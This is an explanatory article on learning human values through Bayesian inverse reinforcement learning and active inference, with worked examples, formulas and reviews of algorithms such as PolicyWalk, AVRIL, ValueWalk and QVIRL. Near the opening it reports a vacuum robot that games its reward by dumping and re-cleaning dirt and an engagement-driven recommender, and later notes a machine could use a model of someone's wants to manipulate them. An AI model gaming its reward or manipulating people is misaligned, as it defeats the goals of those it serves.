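# Learning Human Values Through Bayesian World Models and Active Inference

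## What does it mean to learn values as part of a world model?

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people want from evidence instead of giving it a fixed goal. One family of approaches treats this as ordinary learning about the world. The machine keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings, including the people in them, and the model can be right or wrong about what those people want, just as it can about anything else. These approaches draw on Bayesian statistics, the psychology of how people infer what others think and want, and active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent's own goals are part of its model of the world.

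The motive for having machines learn values is an old worry that the instructions people give them may not capture what people want. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with that warning and adds a textbook example. A designer gives a vacuum robot a reward, meaning a number that the robot tries to make as large as possible over time, for each bit of dirt it cleans up. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. The program has no bug, but the designer's reward left out the goal of a clean floor.

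Recommender systems have the same problem at a much larger scale. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a company that builds a recommender to benefit its users but measures success by the time they spend on the platform. Content that leaves a user angry or misinformed then scores well if it holds the user's attention. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a heating controller raises awkward questions, such as whether it should earn reward for turning on the heat only in winter.

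People who write a bad reward function for a cleaning robot still usually behave in ways that show they want clean floors, so a machine might infer the goal from their behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute an artificial agent's misalignment entirely to missing information, since designers who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. This view probably underestimates the other things that can go wrong, but it explains why Bayesian inference, the standard tool for reasoning with missing information, looked like the natural place to start.

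### Inferring a hidden cause

Suppose someone wakes up, sees that the ground outside is wet, and wonders whether it rained overnight. The rain is a latent variable: nobody observed it directly, so the person has to infer it. To do so they need a generative model, which is a probability distribution that says how hidden causes produce what they observe. Here it has two parts. The prior is the probability of rain before looking outside, say 0.2. The likelihood is the probability of wet ground under each hypothesis, say 0.9 if it rained and 0.1 if it did not, since a neighbour sometimes runs a sprinkler. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of rain after seeing the ground:

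$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet}) = \frac{P(\text{wet} \mid \text{rain})\,P(\text{rain})}{P(\text{wet})}$$

The numerator is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The denominator is the total probability of wet ground, with or without rain, which is 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The posterior is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give the same procedure in general form, which is to choose a prior, choose a model of how the data depend on the hidden quantity, observe the data, and compute the posterior. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. If the person notices that a car parked in the street is dry, and a dry car has probability 0.05 after rain and 0.95 otherwise, the probability of rain drops to about 0.11.

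The denominator is the model evidence, the probability that the model gives to the observed data, averaged over its hidden variables. A rival model with no sprinkler might put the chance of wet ground without rain at only 0.01. Its evidence on a wet morning is then 0.188, against 0.26 for the model with the sprinkler, so a wet morning favours the sprinkler model. A dry morning slightly favours the rival (0.812 against 0.74). Over many mornings, a learner can use these scores to decide which variables its model should contain, which researchers call structure learning. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, note that model evidence rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. In realistic models, the sum in the denominator runs over far too many hidden possibilities to compute, so practical systems approximate it.

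Bayes' rule works the same way if we replace rain with "she prefers tea" and wet ground with "she walked past the coffee machine", but the likelihood is harder to justify. People know fairly well how often rain wets the ground. To estimate how often a tea drinker walks past a coffee machine, a learner needs a model of how people turn wants into actions, and much of the difficulty in learning values comes from specifying this likelihood.

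### Acting in a world only partly seen

A state is a way the world might be at a given moment. An observation is what an agent's sensors deliver, and an action is something the agent can do that may change the state. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use an online shop as their example. The customer's state includes their age, their willingness to keep shopping and the contents of their cart. The shop's actions are the products it suggests. After each suggestion, the customer adds something to the cart, keeps browsing or checks out.

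The shop can observe the cart but often cannot observe the rest of the state. Under this partial observability, the agent's observations do not settle which state the world is in, so it keeps a probability distribution over states and updates it at every step. It first shifts the distribution according to what its last action was likely to do, then reweights each state by how well that state predicts the new observation. Researchers in this field call such distributions the agent's "beliefs", without implying that the agent holds opinions.

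In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to maximise reward, a policy is a rule for choosing the agent's next action from what it has seen so far. In active inference, the word usually means a sequence of actions that the agent might carry out.

The standard formal model of such a problem, the partially observable Markov decision process, also includes a reward for taking an action in a state. The designer writes the goal by hand into this reward, and the other components describe how the world works. Either part can cause harm, as Levine shows with a delivery drone. The drone will carry a bomb instead of a pizza if its goal is changed. Even with a harmless goal, it will leave the pizza among moving cars if its map wrongly marks a highway as the customer's address.

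### Other people's values and the agent's own preferences

Two quite different methods can replace the hand-written reward. People often confuse them because both put "preferences" inside a world model and learn them with Bayesian inference.

Learning values as part of a world model can mean treating human values as a hidden fact about other people, which the agent estimates as it would estimate rainfall. A shop's model, for example, could include a customer's tastes among the things the shop cannot see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build their version around a reward function with a parameter, θ, that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching what the human does. Its own objective stays fixed throughout, which is to maximize the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. They deliberately keep the human's desires separate from the robot's.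 A robot that watches people in the morning can infer a desire for coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee", they write. It should learn that the human wants coffee and make some.

In active inference, the preferences in an agent's model are its own. Da Costa and colleagues describe an agent whose generative model gives higher probability to the sensations it prefers, which makes the courses of action that lead to those sensations more plausible under the model. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, give the example of a person whose body is at 35°C. This state is improbable under the person's own model, so the person is "surprised" in a technical sense and has a motive to get warm. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, leave reward out of their formal model of the environment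 because the agent's preference prior, the probability distribution that represents what it wants, serves the same purpose.

The difference does not lie in the notation. Sajid and colleagues show how to turn a utility *U* (a score for how good each outcome *o* is) into a preference prior: raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1. In symbols,

$$P(o) = \frac{e^{U(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{U(o')}}$$

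Exponentiating a reward function's scores and normalising the results turns them into a preference prior, and taking logarithms reverses the conversion. An outcome that scores one point higher than another becomes about 2.7 times as probable, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. However, an agent that tries to match a distribution may behave differently from one that maximises a reward.

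The two ideas differ in whose preferences the agent learns and from what. Sajid and colleagues describe agents that learn their preference prior from their own experience. The agent finds out which outcomes it can achieve, and those become the outcomes it prefers. This process involves no human, so an agent could be very good at it and know nothing about what anyone else wants. The coffee-making robot, by contrast, learns a great deal about a human's preferences, but its own objective never changes. An experiment in which an agent acquires its own preferences is therefore not evidence that it would acquire those of the people around it. For an agent to acquire human values through active inference, someone has to add a step in which the agent models another agent's preferences and then gives them weight in its own.

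### Where the two lines came from

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace the idea of inferring objectives from behaviour to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the problem of inverse optimal control, which asks what objective a given controller is optimal for. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the question to learning agents. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave it its standard form, which is to extract a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They also found the main obstacle, which is that many reward functions fit any observed behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. To choose among them, they used heuristics that favoured the reward function that most clearly distinguished the observed behaviour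 from the alternatives. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which puts an explicit prior on reward functions, followed in 2007.

Psychologists were meanwhile building similar models to explain how people understand one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that an observer works out someone's goal by inverting a generative model in which people act more or less rationally to get what they want. This proposal built on Daniel Dennett's argument that people predict one another by assuming rational pursuit of desires, and on experiments in the 1990s which found that infants under a year old expect even moving shapes to take efficient routes to a goal. In a fuller account, *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared their models with the judgements of people who watched animated figures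 move through simple mazes. Baker and colleagues noted the similarity to Ng and Russell's work, and treated "inverse planning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" as names for one kind of problem.

Active inference has a separate origin, in theories of the brain. It goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century idea that perception is unconscious inference. In the mid-2000s the neuroscientist Karl Friston extended existing Bayesian accounts of perception by proposing that action serves the same objective as perception and learning. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) tested this idea on the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back away from it. The researchers specified the desired behaviour as a probability distribution over states and reported that they did not need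 reward, value or utility. However, they chose that distribution themselves, so they still wrote the goal by hand, as a distribution instead of a reward function.

Inverse reinforcement learning reached AI alignment before active inference did. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that the field began publishing in earnest around 2015. It suggests that one common definition of alignment, as the coordination of objective functions, probably stems from the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) combined the two approaches by learning an active inference agent's preference prior from expert behaviour, which it presented as a new approach to inverse reinforcement learning. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*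 (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) combined them in a proposal for alignment, suggesting that an agent should infer other agents' world models, including their preferences, and act to fulfil those preferences.

Research on inverse reinforcement learning and research on active inference remain mostly separate. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value as a label together with a function that measures how far a thing promotes or demotes it. In active inference, Torresan and colleagues observed at the end of 2025 that researchers had given hardly any attention to how to specify an agent's preference distribution. This gap is surprising because the theory relies so heavily on that distribution, and it is serious for anyone who hopes to use the distribution to represent human values.

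For either line to produce a machine that does what people want, the machine must infer their values correctly from limited evidence. It must represent those values in concepts that match the ones people care about, even in situations where nobody has shown it what they would do. It must also act on those values. Learning them does not guarantee this, because a machine could also use an accurate model of what someone wants to manipulate them.

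## How can Bayesian inference work out what someone wants from what they do?

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning treats a person's reward function as a latent variable and the person's actions as evidence about it. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) set out the form that most later work still uses. Their method takes a known model of the environment and a record of the person's actions, and assigns a probability to each reward function the person might have. It assumes that the person's beliefs about the environment are correct. Interpreting the actions of someone who wrongly thinks the nearest café has closed requires a model that infers beliefs as well as wants.

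### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A learner that knows nothing about the person can start with a uniform prior over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir suggest using a prior that peaks at zero if most situations probably matter little to the person. A learner that knows more can build that knowledge into the prior. In simulated adventure games, they used a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, because a locked door makes little difference to a player who is already picking up the treasure. The learner recovered the true rewards more accurately with this prior than with the generic ones.

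The likelihood has to connect rewards to actions, and it does so through action values. The value of an action, written *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), is the total reward a person can expect if they take action *a* in state *s* and then act as well as possible, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones. Ramachandran and Amir assume that people choose actions with higher values more often, but not always:

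$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Under the noisy-rationality assumption, β measures how reliably a person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action. The odds of their choosing one action over another depend only on β times the difference in the actions' values. If one action is worth a point more than another, the person is 2.7 times as likely to choose it when β = 1, but only 1.1 times as likely when β = 0.1.

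The noise allows for the person's mistakes. If the model assumed perfect rationality, a single mistake would give the true reward function a probability of zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person is trying to collect reward, as opposed to exploring, and follows the same rule throughout. The learner can then treat each choice as a separate piece of evidence and multiply the likelihoods:

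$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

Here *D* is the record of states and actions, and the posterior on the left is the learner's answer to what the person wants.

### The walk to the far café

Suppose a person walks past a near café that sells tea and goes on to a far one that sells coffee. She values her favourite drink at 3 and the other at 1. The walk subtracts 1 from that value if she goes to the near café and 2 if she goes to the far one. The learner is given these numbers but not which drink is her favourite, so it starts by giving each drink a probability of 1/2.

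| Her favourite | Value of near café (tea) | Value of far café (coffee) | Chance she walks to the far café, β = 1 | The same chance, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Tea | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

With β = 1, the posterior probability that she prefers coffee is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05), or about 0.94. A tea drinker would have had to walk further for a worse drink, which is very unlikely under this model. With β = 0.1, the posterior is 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.43), or about 0.55. The same walk now provides almost no evidence about her preference, because the model predicts that people choose the wrong café nearly half the time.

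People reveal more about what they want when they make an effort to get it. If she had stopped at the near café instead, the learner with β = 1 would have put the probability of coffee at 0.22. Stopping there is weaker evidence for tea than the long walk was for coffee, because a coffee drinker might well settle for tea to save the walk.

More data can make up for a low β. After thirteen walks to the far café, the learner with β = 0.1 also reaches 0.94. But this assumes the walks are independent evidence. If she goes there because her office is next door, the thirteen walks repeat the same misleading clue, and the learner becomes confident for no good reason.

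Researchers usually choose the value of β themselves. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) treat it as known in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and note that this is the usual practice. Estimating β from behaviour is difficult because multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. Someone who seems to choose drinks carelessly may not care much which drink they get. This is an example of Ng and Russell's finding that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

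### Do people infer goals this way?

People work out what others want all the time, so a model's inferences can naturally be compared with theirs. The 2009 maze study by Baker and colleagues had three experiments, each of which introduced the moving figures as intelligent aliens heading for a goal.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations. Each one paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap. When the alien walked around a solid wall, viewers thought A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap and the alien still walked around it, they thought B much less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The noisy-rationality likelihood produces the same inference because it compares the alien's route with others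 it could have taken.

Another 16 people then watched complete paths and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the last experiment, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted which route it would take from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with three Bayesian models, which differed in the kinds of goals they allowed, and with a simple rule based only on the alien's latest move. The table shows how each correlated with people's judgements.

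| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal, possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best Bayesian model fits very well in all three experiments, but the first column is weaker evidence than it looks because the simple rule fits almost as well. Most of the difference between them comes from a few animations in which the latest move fits both A and B. When the alien had earlier gone around a wall with a gap, viewers still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the simple rule gave them about equal ratings. The third experiment separates the models much more clearly, but no single model fit best in all three, so the researchers needed different assumptions about goals for different tasks.

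In the first experiment, the model with one fixed goal fitted best at β = 0.5, and the model with changing goals fitted best at β = 2. A learner that doesn't allow for a change of mind has to treat one as noise, so it learns less from every step. Across the three experiments, the best model's β ranged from 0.5 to 5. So even in one kind of maze, no single value described how rational people expected the aliens to be, and the café example shows how much can depend on that value.

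These experiments on how observers interpret actions support the idea that people assume others are noisily rational, at least in mazes. They don't show that people actually behave that way, and a machine that learns from human behaviour needs them to.

### Why the computation is expensive

In the café example, the learner found the action values with a few subtractions. In a city with hundreds of streets and shops, it would have to work out the best route from every corner for each reward function it considered. Ordinary reinforcement learning solves this full planning problem once, for a single reward function, but Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning may need to solve it thousands of times.

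Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that takes a random walk through the possible reward functions and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small change to the rewards and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. The model evidence cancels out of this ratio, so the algorithm never has to compute it. Their version, PolicyWalk, also keeps track of the best policy for the current rewards. After a small change in rewards, that policy is often still the best, and the new action values can be computed with linear algebra. When the best policy does change, PolicyWalk uses the old one as the starting point for replanning, which usually takes only a few steps.

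They tested it on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated agents that acted well but not perfectly. It recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. They also proved that, under a uniform prior and a suitable limit on the size of the rewards, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. This growth is manageable for a small maze, but the result doesn't help when the states are continuous, as with a robot arm or a hospital patient.

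Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that in such settings, planning for just one reward function can take hours of neural network training. Their method, AVRIL, replaces the random walk with variational inference. The learner picks a simple family of distributions, here bell curves, and adjusts their parameters to match the true posterior as closely as possible. To do this, it maximises a lower bound on the log model evidence, which is equivalent to minimising variational free energy, the central quantity in active inference.

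AVRIL trains two networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each situation, and the other estimates action values. A penalty keeps the two consistent, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve a separate planning problem. Chan and van der Schaar trained it on records of intensive-care patients, where it predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the rival methods did. The reward it inferred for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. Nobody knows the doctors' true reward function, though, so it is unclear whether AVRIL found the reasons for their decisions.

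AVRIL's shortcut has a price. It keeps a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the action values, and this makes its posterior far too narrow. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by turning the calculation around. Getting from rewards to action values requires planning, but getting back takes one line:

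$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The reward for an action is the action's value minus the discounted expected value of the best choice available afterwards. An algorithm called ValueWalk therefore takes a random walk through action values and calculates the rewards from them as it goes. On a grid with 9 squares, PolicyWalk needed 0.86 seconds for each effectively independent sample and ValueWalk needed 0.20 seconds. With 144 squares, PolicyWalk needed 246 seconds and ValueWalk needed 0.77 seconds.

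ValueWalk also works with continuous states. On three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, it reached near-expert performance from fewer demonstrations than AVRIL. But training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

The newest method, QVIRL, is meant to be both fast and accurate. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) apply variational inference to the action values, including the correlations between them, and derive the rewards with the same equation. In tests on 100 random grids of 64 squares, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward about 90% of the time, as they should, compared with 52% for AVRIL's. QVIRL is also the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations of each Atari game, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, close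 to the 20.0 and 740 of a leading imitation method that gives no measure of uncertainty.

This is real progress on the computation, but it isn't evidence about people. The demonstrators in the grids and the Atari games were simulated agents that followed the noisy-rationality rule, so a well-calibrated posterior shows that the algorithm works when demonstrators follow that rule. If people deviate from it systematically, the intervals could be just as narrow but much less accurate.

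### What a posterior adds to a best guess

After the walk to the far café, the best guess is that the person prefers coffee, whether the posterior probability is 0.94 or 0.55. A learner that keeps only this guess would treat the two cases alike. Keeping the posterior lets it account for the 45% chance of being wrong in the second case, where watching her for another week might be worthwhile.

A posterior can also show which explanations remain possible. In one of ValueWalk's test grids, the demonstrator always headed for a corner square where the episode ended. The true reward there was 10, but ValueWalk's posterior also included mildly negative values, though only in combination with negative rewards elsewhere, because someone might hurry to the exit to escape something worse. In the same grid, AVRIL's posterior missed a hazard with a reward of −30. The demonstrator never stepped on that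 square, and AVRIL, which works without a map of the environment, estimated its reward to be no lower than that of most other squares. A version with a map fixed this.

But uncertainty alone doesn't make an agent careful. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the highest expected reward under the posterior is the best policy for the average reward function. An agent that maximises expected reward and learns nothing further will therefore act as if it were certain that the average reward function was correct. To benefit from the rest of the posterior, it must either be averse to risk or be able to gather more evidence.

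Bajgar and colleagues tried the first option in their 2026 grids by choosing policies that did best in the worst 10% of cases under the posterior. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, this caution lowered QVIRL's true score from 70.8 to 66.9 and hardly changed its worst-case score (49.0 to 49.7). With ValueWalk's more exact posterior, the worst-case score rose from 59.9 to 62.1 and the true score held steady. Caution depends on the unlikely parts of the posterior, which fast approximations estimate least accurately.

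Gathering more evidence looks more promising. In active inverse reinforcement learning, the learner chooses which situations a person demonstrates. This saves people's time, and it can cover dangerous situations that rarely come up on their own. One earlier method requested demonstrations where the person's actions were hardest to predict, but Bajgar and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can stop learning completely. Their example is a "jail" square that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally useless, so the person acts at random, and the method keeps requesting demonstrations from that square.

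Their alternative, PAC-EIG, selects the demonstration that is expected to reveal most about where the learner's current policy falls short of the best one. They proved bounds on how many demonstrations it needs, on average, before the policy is very probably close to the best. This was the first such guarantee for imperfect demonstrators. The proof covers finite environments and a known β. QVIRL has since extended active learning to larger environments. In the spacecraft task, it learned much faster from demonstrations it chose than from random ones.

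### When the demonstrators want different things

All of these methods assume one person, or several who want the same thing. If half of a café's customers love tea and half love coffee, a learner that fits one reward function to all of them will infer a mild liking for both, which none of them has. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a prior that leaves the number of reward functions open, so the learner infers how many kinds of people there are while it infers what each kind wants.

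One experiment simulated 20 walks on a grid of coloured objects, half by agents that liked red and avoided blue, and half by agents with the opposite taste. The algorithm sorted all the walks correctly. With a third type of agent added, it found the right number of groups but often put walks in the wrong one, scoring 0.48 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On those grids, agents with different tastes often took similar walks.

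The algorithm sorted the agents perfectly, but by one measure it was much worse at learning what they wanted. Katupilla and Lakshminath describe the important features as accurately recovered, yet they report an average distance of 1.355 between the true and inferred preferences, after scaling each to length 1. Two unrelated sets of preferences would be about 1.41 apart. Part of the error may come from the default grid, which contained no blue objects, so the agents that liked blue could only show that they disliked red.

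## How does active inference put preferences inside the world model?

The coffee-making robot described earlier keeps its objective separate from its model of the world. An active inference agent has no separate objective, and chooses between plans by comparing what it predicts will happen under each one with its preference prior. This comparison can rank plans in an order that few people would intend, so anyone who hopes to encode human values this way needs to know how it works.

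### Free energy in perception

Before an agent can compare plans, it has to work out what state the world is in. It does this by lowering its variational free energy, which measures how badly its current beliefs fit its model and its observations. If *Q*(*s*) is the agent's belief about the hidden state *s*, and *o* is what it has observed, the free energy is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)\big] = D_{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\big] - \ln P(o)$$

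The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over states, weighted by *Q*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The last term, −ln *P*(*o*), is the surprise, or negative log model evidence. Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is never lower than surprise, and the two are equal when the agent's belief is the exact posterior.

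In the earlier wet-ground example, the model evidence was 0.26, so the surprise is 1.35 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Someone who saw the wet ground but kept their original 0.2 probability of rain would have a free energy of 1.86 nats. Raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the free energy to 1.43 nats, and raising it to the correct 0.69 lowers the free energy to 1.35.

Free energy also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the new belief from the prior, and accuracy is the average log probability of the observation under the new belief. Moving the belief from 0.2 to 0.69 adds 0.57 nats of complexity but improves accuracy by 1.08 nats, so free energy falls. Greater complexity raises free energy here, which becomes important in the dispute over how agents should score plans.

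### The parts of a discrete model

When the states, observations and time steps are discrete, researchers usually write the model as four arrays. For a simple heating controller they might contain the following:

- A, the likelihood: how probable each thermometer reading is in a warm room and in a cold one.
- B, the transitions: how probable the room is to become warm or cold after each action, such as switching on the heater.
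- C, the preferences: the controller's preference prior, for example 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold.
- D, the initial state: how probable it is that the room is warm at the start.

A, B and D describe how the world works, and the agent can learn them from experience. Designers normally fix C in advance, although some agents learn that too. Torresan and colleagues say the agent compares how things are with how they should be for it. Its predictions differ from plan to plan, while its preference prior stays the same. The controller can therefore predict a cold room while preferring a warm one.

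*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) points out that C can apply either to observations or to hidden states. The choice affects what the agent tries to achieve. Holding a lamp under the thermometer would satisfy a controller that prefers warm readings, but not one that prefers a warm room, provided its model can tell a warm room from a heated thermometer.

### Scoring a plan

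Variational free energy requires an observation, but an agent choosing a plan has not yet made the observations that the plan would produce. It therefore scores each plan π by its expected free energy, *G*, and lower scores are better. One way to write the score is

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln C(o)\big] - I(\pi)$$

The first term is expected utility with its sign reversed, where the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability. The second is information gain, *I*, which is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about hidden states. A plan scores well if it leads to preferred outcomes or helps the agent learn about hidden states.

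Suppose the person who saw the wet ground is deciding whether to look at the parked car. With the probabilities given earlier, looking has an expected information gain of 0.43 nats, which is about 70% of the person's remaining uncertainty about the rain. Looking at the same wet ground again would provide no new information.

Information gain also equals the entropy (unpredictability) of the observations, minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state:

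$$I(\pi) = H\big[Q(o\mid\pi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]$$

Substituting this into the score and combining the first two terms gives the other common reading:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would be even to an agent that knew the state, as with a thermometer that gives random readings. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that the formulation in terms of risk and ambiguity is equal to the one in terms of utility and information, so an agent that seeks utility and information also avoids risk and ambiguity.

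Both are simplifications of a more general definition. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, starts from a joint preference distribution over observations and states, *P̃*(*o*, *s*), and splits it into *C*(*o*) and *P̃*(*s* | *o*). The full score is then

$$G_{\text{full}}(\pi) = G(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{KL}\big[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,\tilde P(s\mid o)\big]\Big]$$

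The extra term is never negative, so the popular score is a lower bound on the full one. A plan can look good on the popular score and much worse on the full one if it would leave the agent with beliefs very different from *P̃*(*s* | *o*). When observations reveal the state completely, the extra term and the ambiguity are both zero. Only risk remains, so this is the simplest case for seeing what the preferences do.

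### Why the agent passes up certain success

Suppose the controller can see directly whether the room is warm, and its preference prior is 0.9 for warm (good) and 0.1 for cold (bad). It has three plans, which predict a warm room with probability 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0. The risk of the first is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.044 \text{ nats}$$

The table gives the scores for all three plans and a fourth for comparison. Expected surprise, the average of −ln *C*(*o*), is expected utility with its sign reversed. Subtracting the entropy of the outcomes from expected surprise gives the risk.

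| Chance of a warm room | Expected surprise | Entropy of outcomes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.8 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

An agent that maximised expected utility would choose the plan that is certain to succeed, since that plan has the lowest expected surprise. The active inference agent ranks the plan with a 0.8 chance of success above the certain one. If a plan with a 0.9 chance were available, the agent would choose that one, because its predictions would match its preferences exactly, including a cold room one time in ten.

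In this example, the entropy of outcomes is also the information gain, because the agent is uncertain how the plan will turn out and then finds out. But a less reliable heater only makes the result less predictable, and the information gained by observing that result doesn't help the controller warm the room.

The number 0.9 therefore sets both how strongly the agent prefers warm to cold and a target for how often the room should be warm. Someone asked to put a preference into numbers would probably think only about its strength. If the bad outcome were a patient receiving the wrong drug, a designer who wrote 0.1 to mean "much worse" would have built an agent that prefers a small chance of the error to none.

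A target distribution may seem more natural than a ranking for some values. For example, a listener might want jazz on 70% of evenings and classical music on the rest. But if the agent scores each evening separately, as many implementations do, it matches each night's predicted probabilities to the target, which may not produce that mixture. A fixed schedule of seven jazz evenings and three classical ones has positive risk every night, because each night's music is certain. Choosing at random each night with a 70% chance of jazz has zero risk, even though ten evenings may not include exactly seven of jazz.

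Sharper preferences reduce the problem. The agent ranks certain success above the 0.8 plan once the preferred probability of warmth exceeds about 0.924. At a preferred probability of 0.99, certain success has a risk of 0.010 and the 0.8 plan has a risk of 0.429. But the agent would still rank a plan that failed one time in fifty, with a risk of 0.004, above one that never failed. Whenever the bad outcome has a nonzero preferred probability, some plan that can fail will rank above certain success.

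### When preferences behave like rewards

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) compared active inference with reward maximisation in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. They turned rewards into preferences with the exponential formula given earlier, after multiplying every reward by a factor β. Here β is part of the agent's preferences, whereas in the noisy-rationality model it described how reliably a person acts. Doubling β in the heating example raises the preferred probability of warmth from 0.9 to about 0.988. Da Costa and colleagues proved that as β grows without limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest reward and the agent can observe states directly, the agent picks the one that leaves its future states most varied.

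This result covers fixed sequences of actions, and a fixed sequence may not be the best way to act. Suppose an agent has to buy milk from one of two shops, and only one is open. It can phone first to find out which. The sequence "phone, then go to the left-hand shop" has a 0.5 chance of success, the same as going there without phoning. The call is useful only if the agent can decide where to go after hearing the answer.

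Da Costa and colleagues showed that the standard method of active inference is guaranteed to maximise reward only when planning one step ahead, even with extremely sharp preferences. A recursive version, called sophisticated inference, works out what the agent would do in each situation that might follow, and it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Both results assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers hidden states exactly, assumptions that practical versions usually don't meet.

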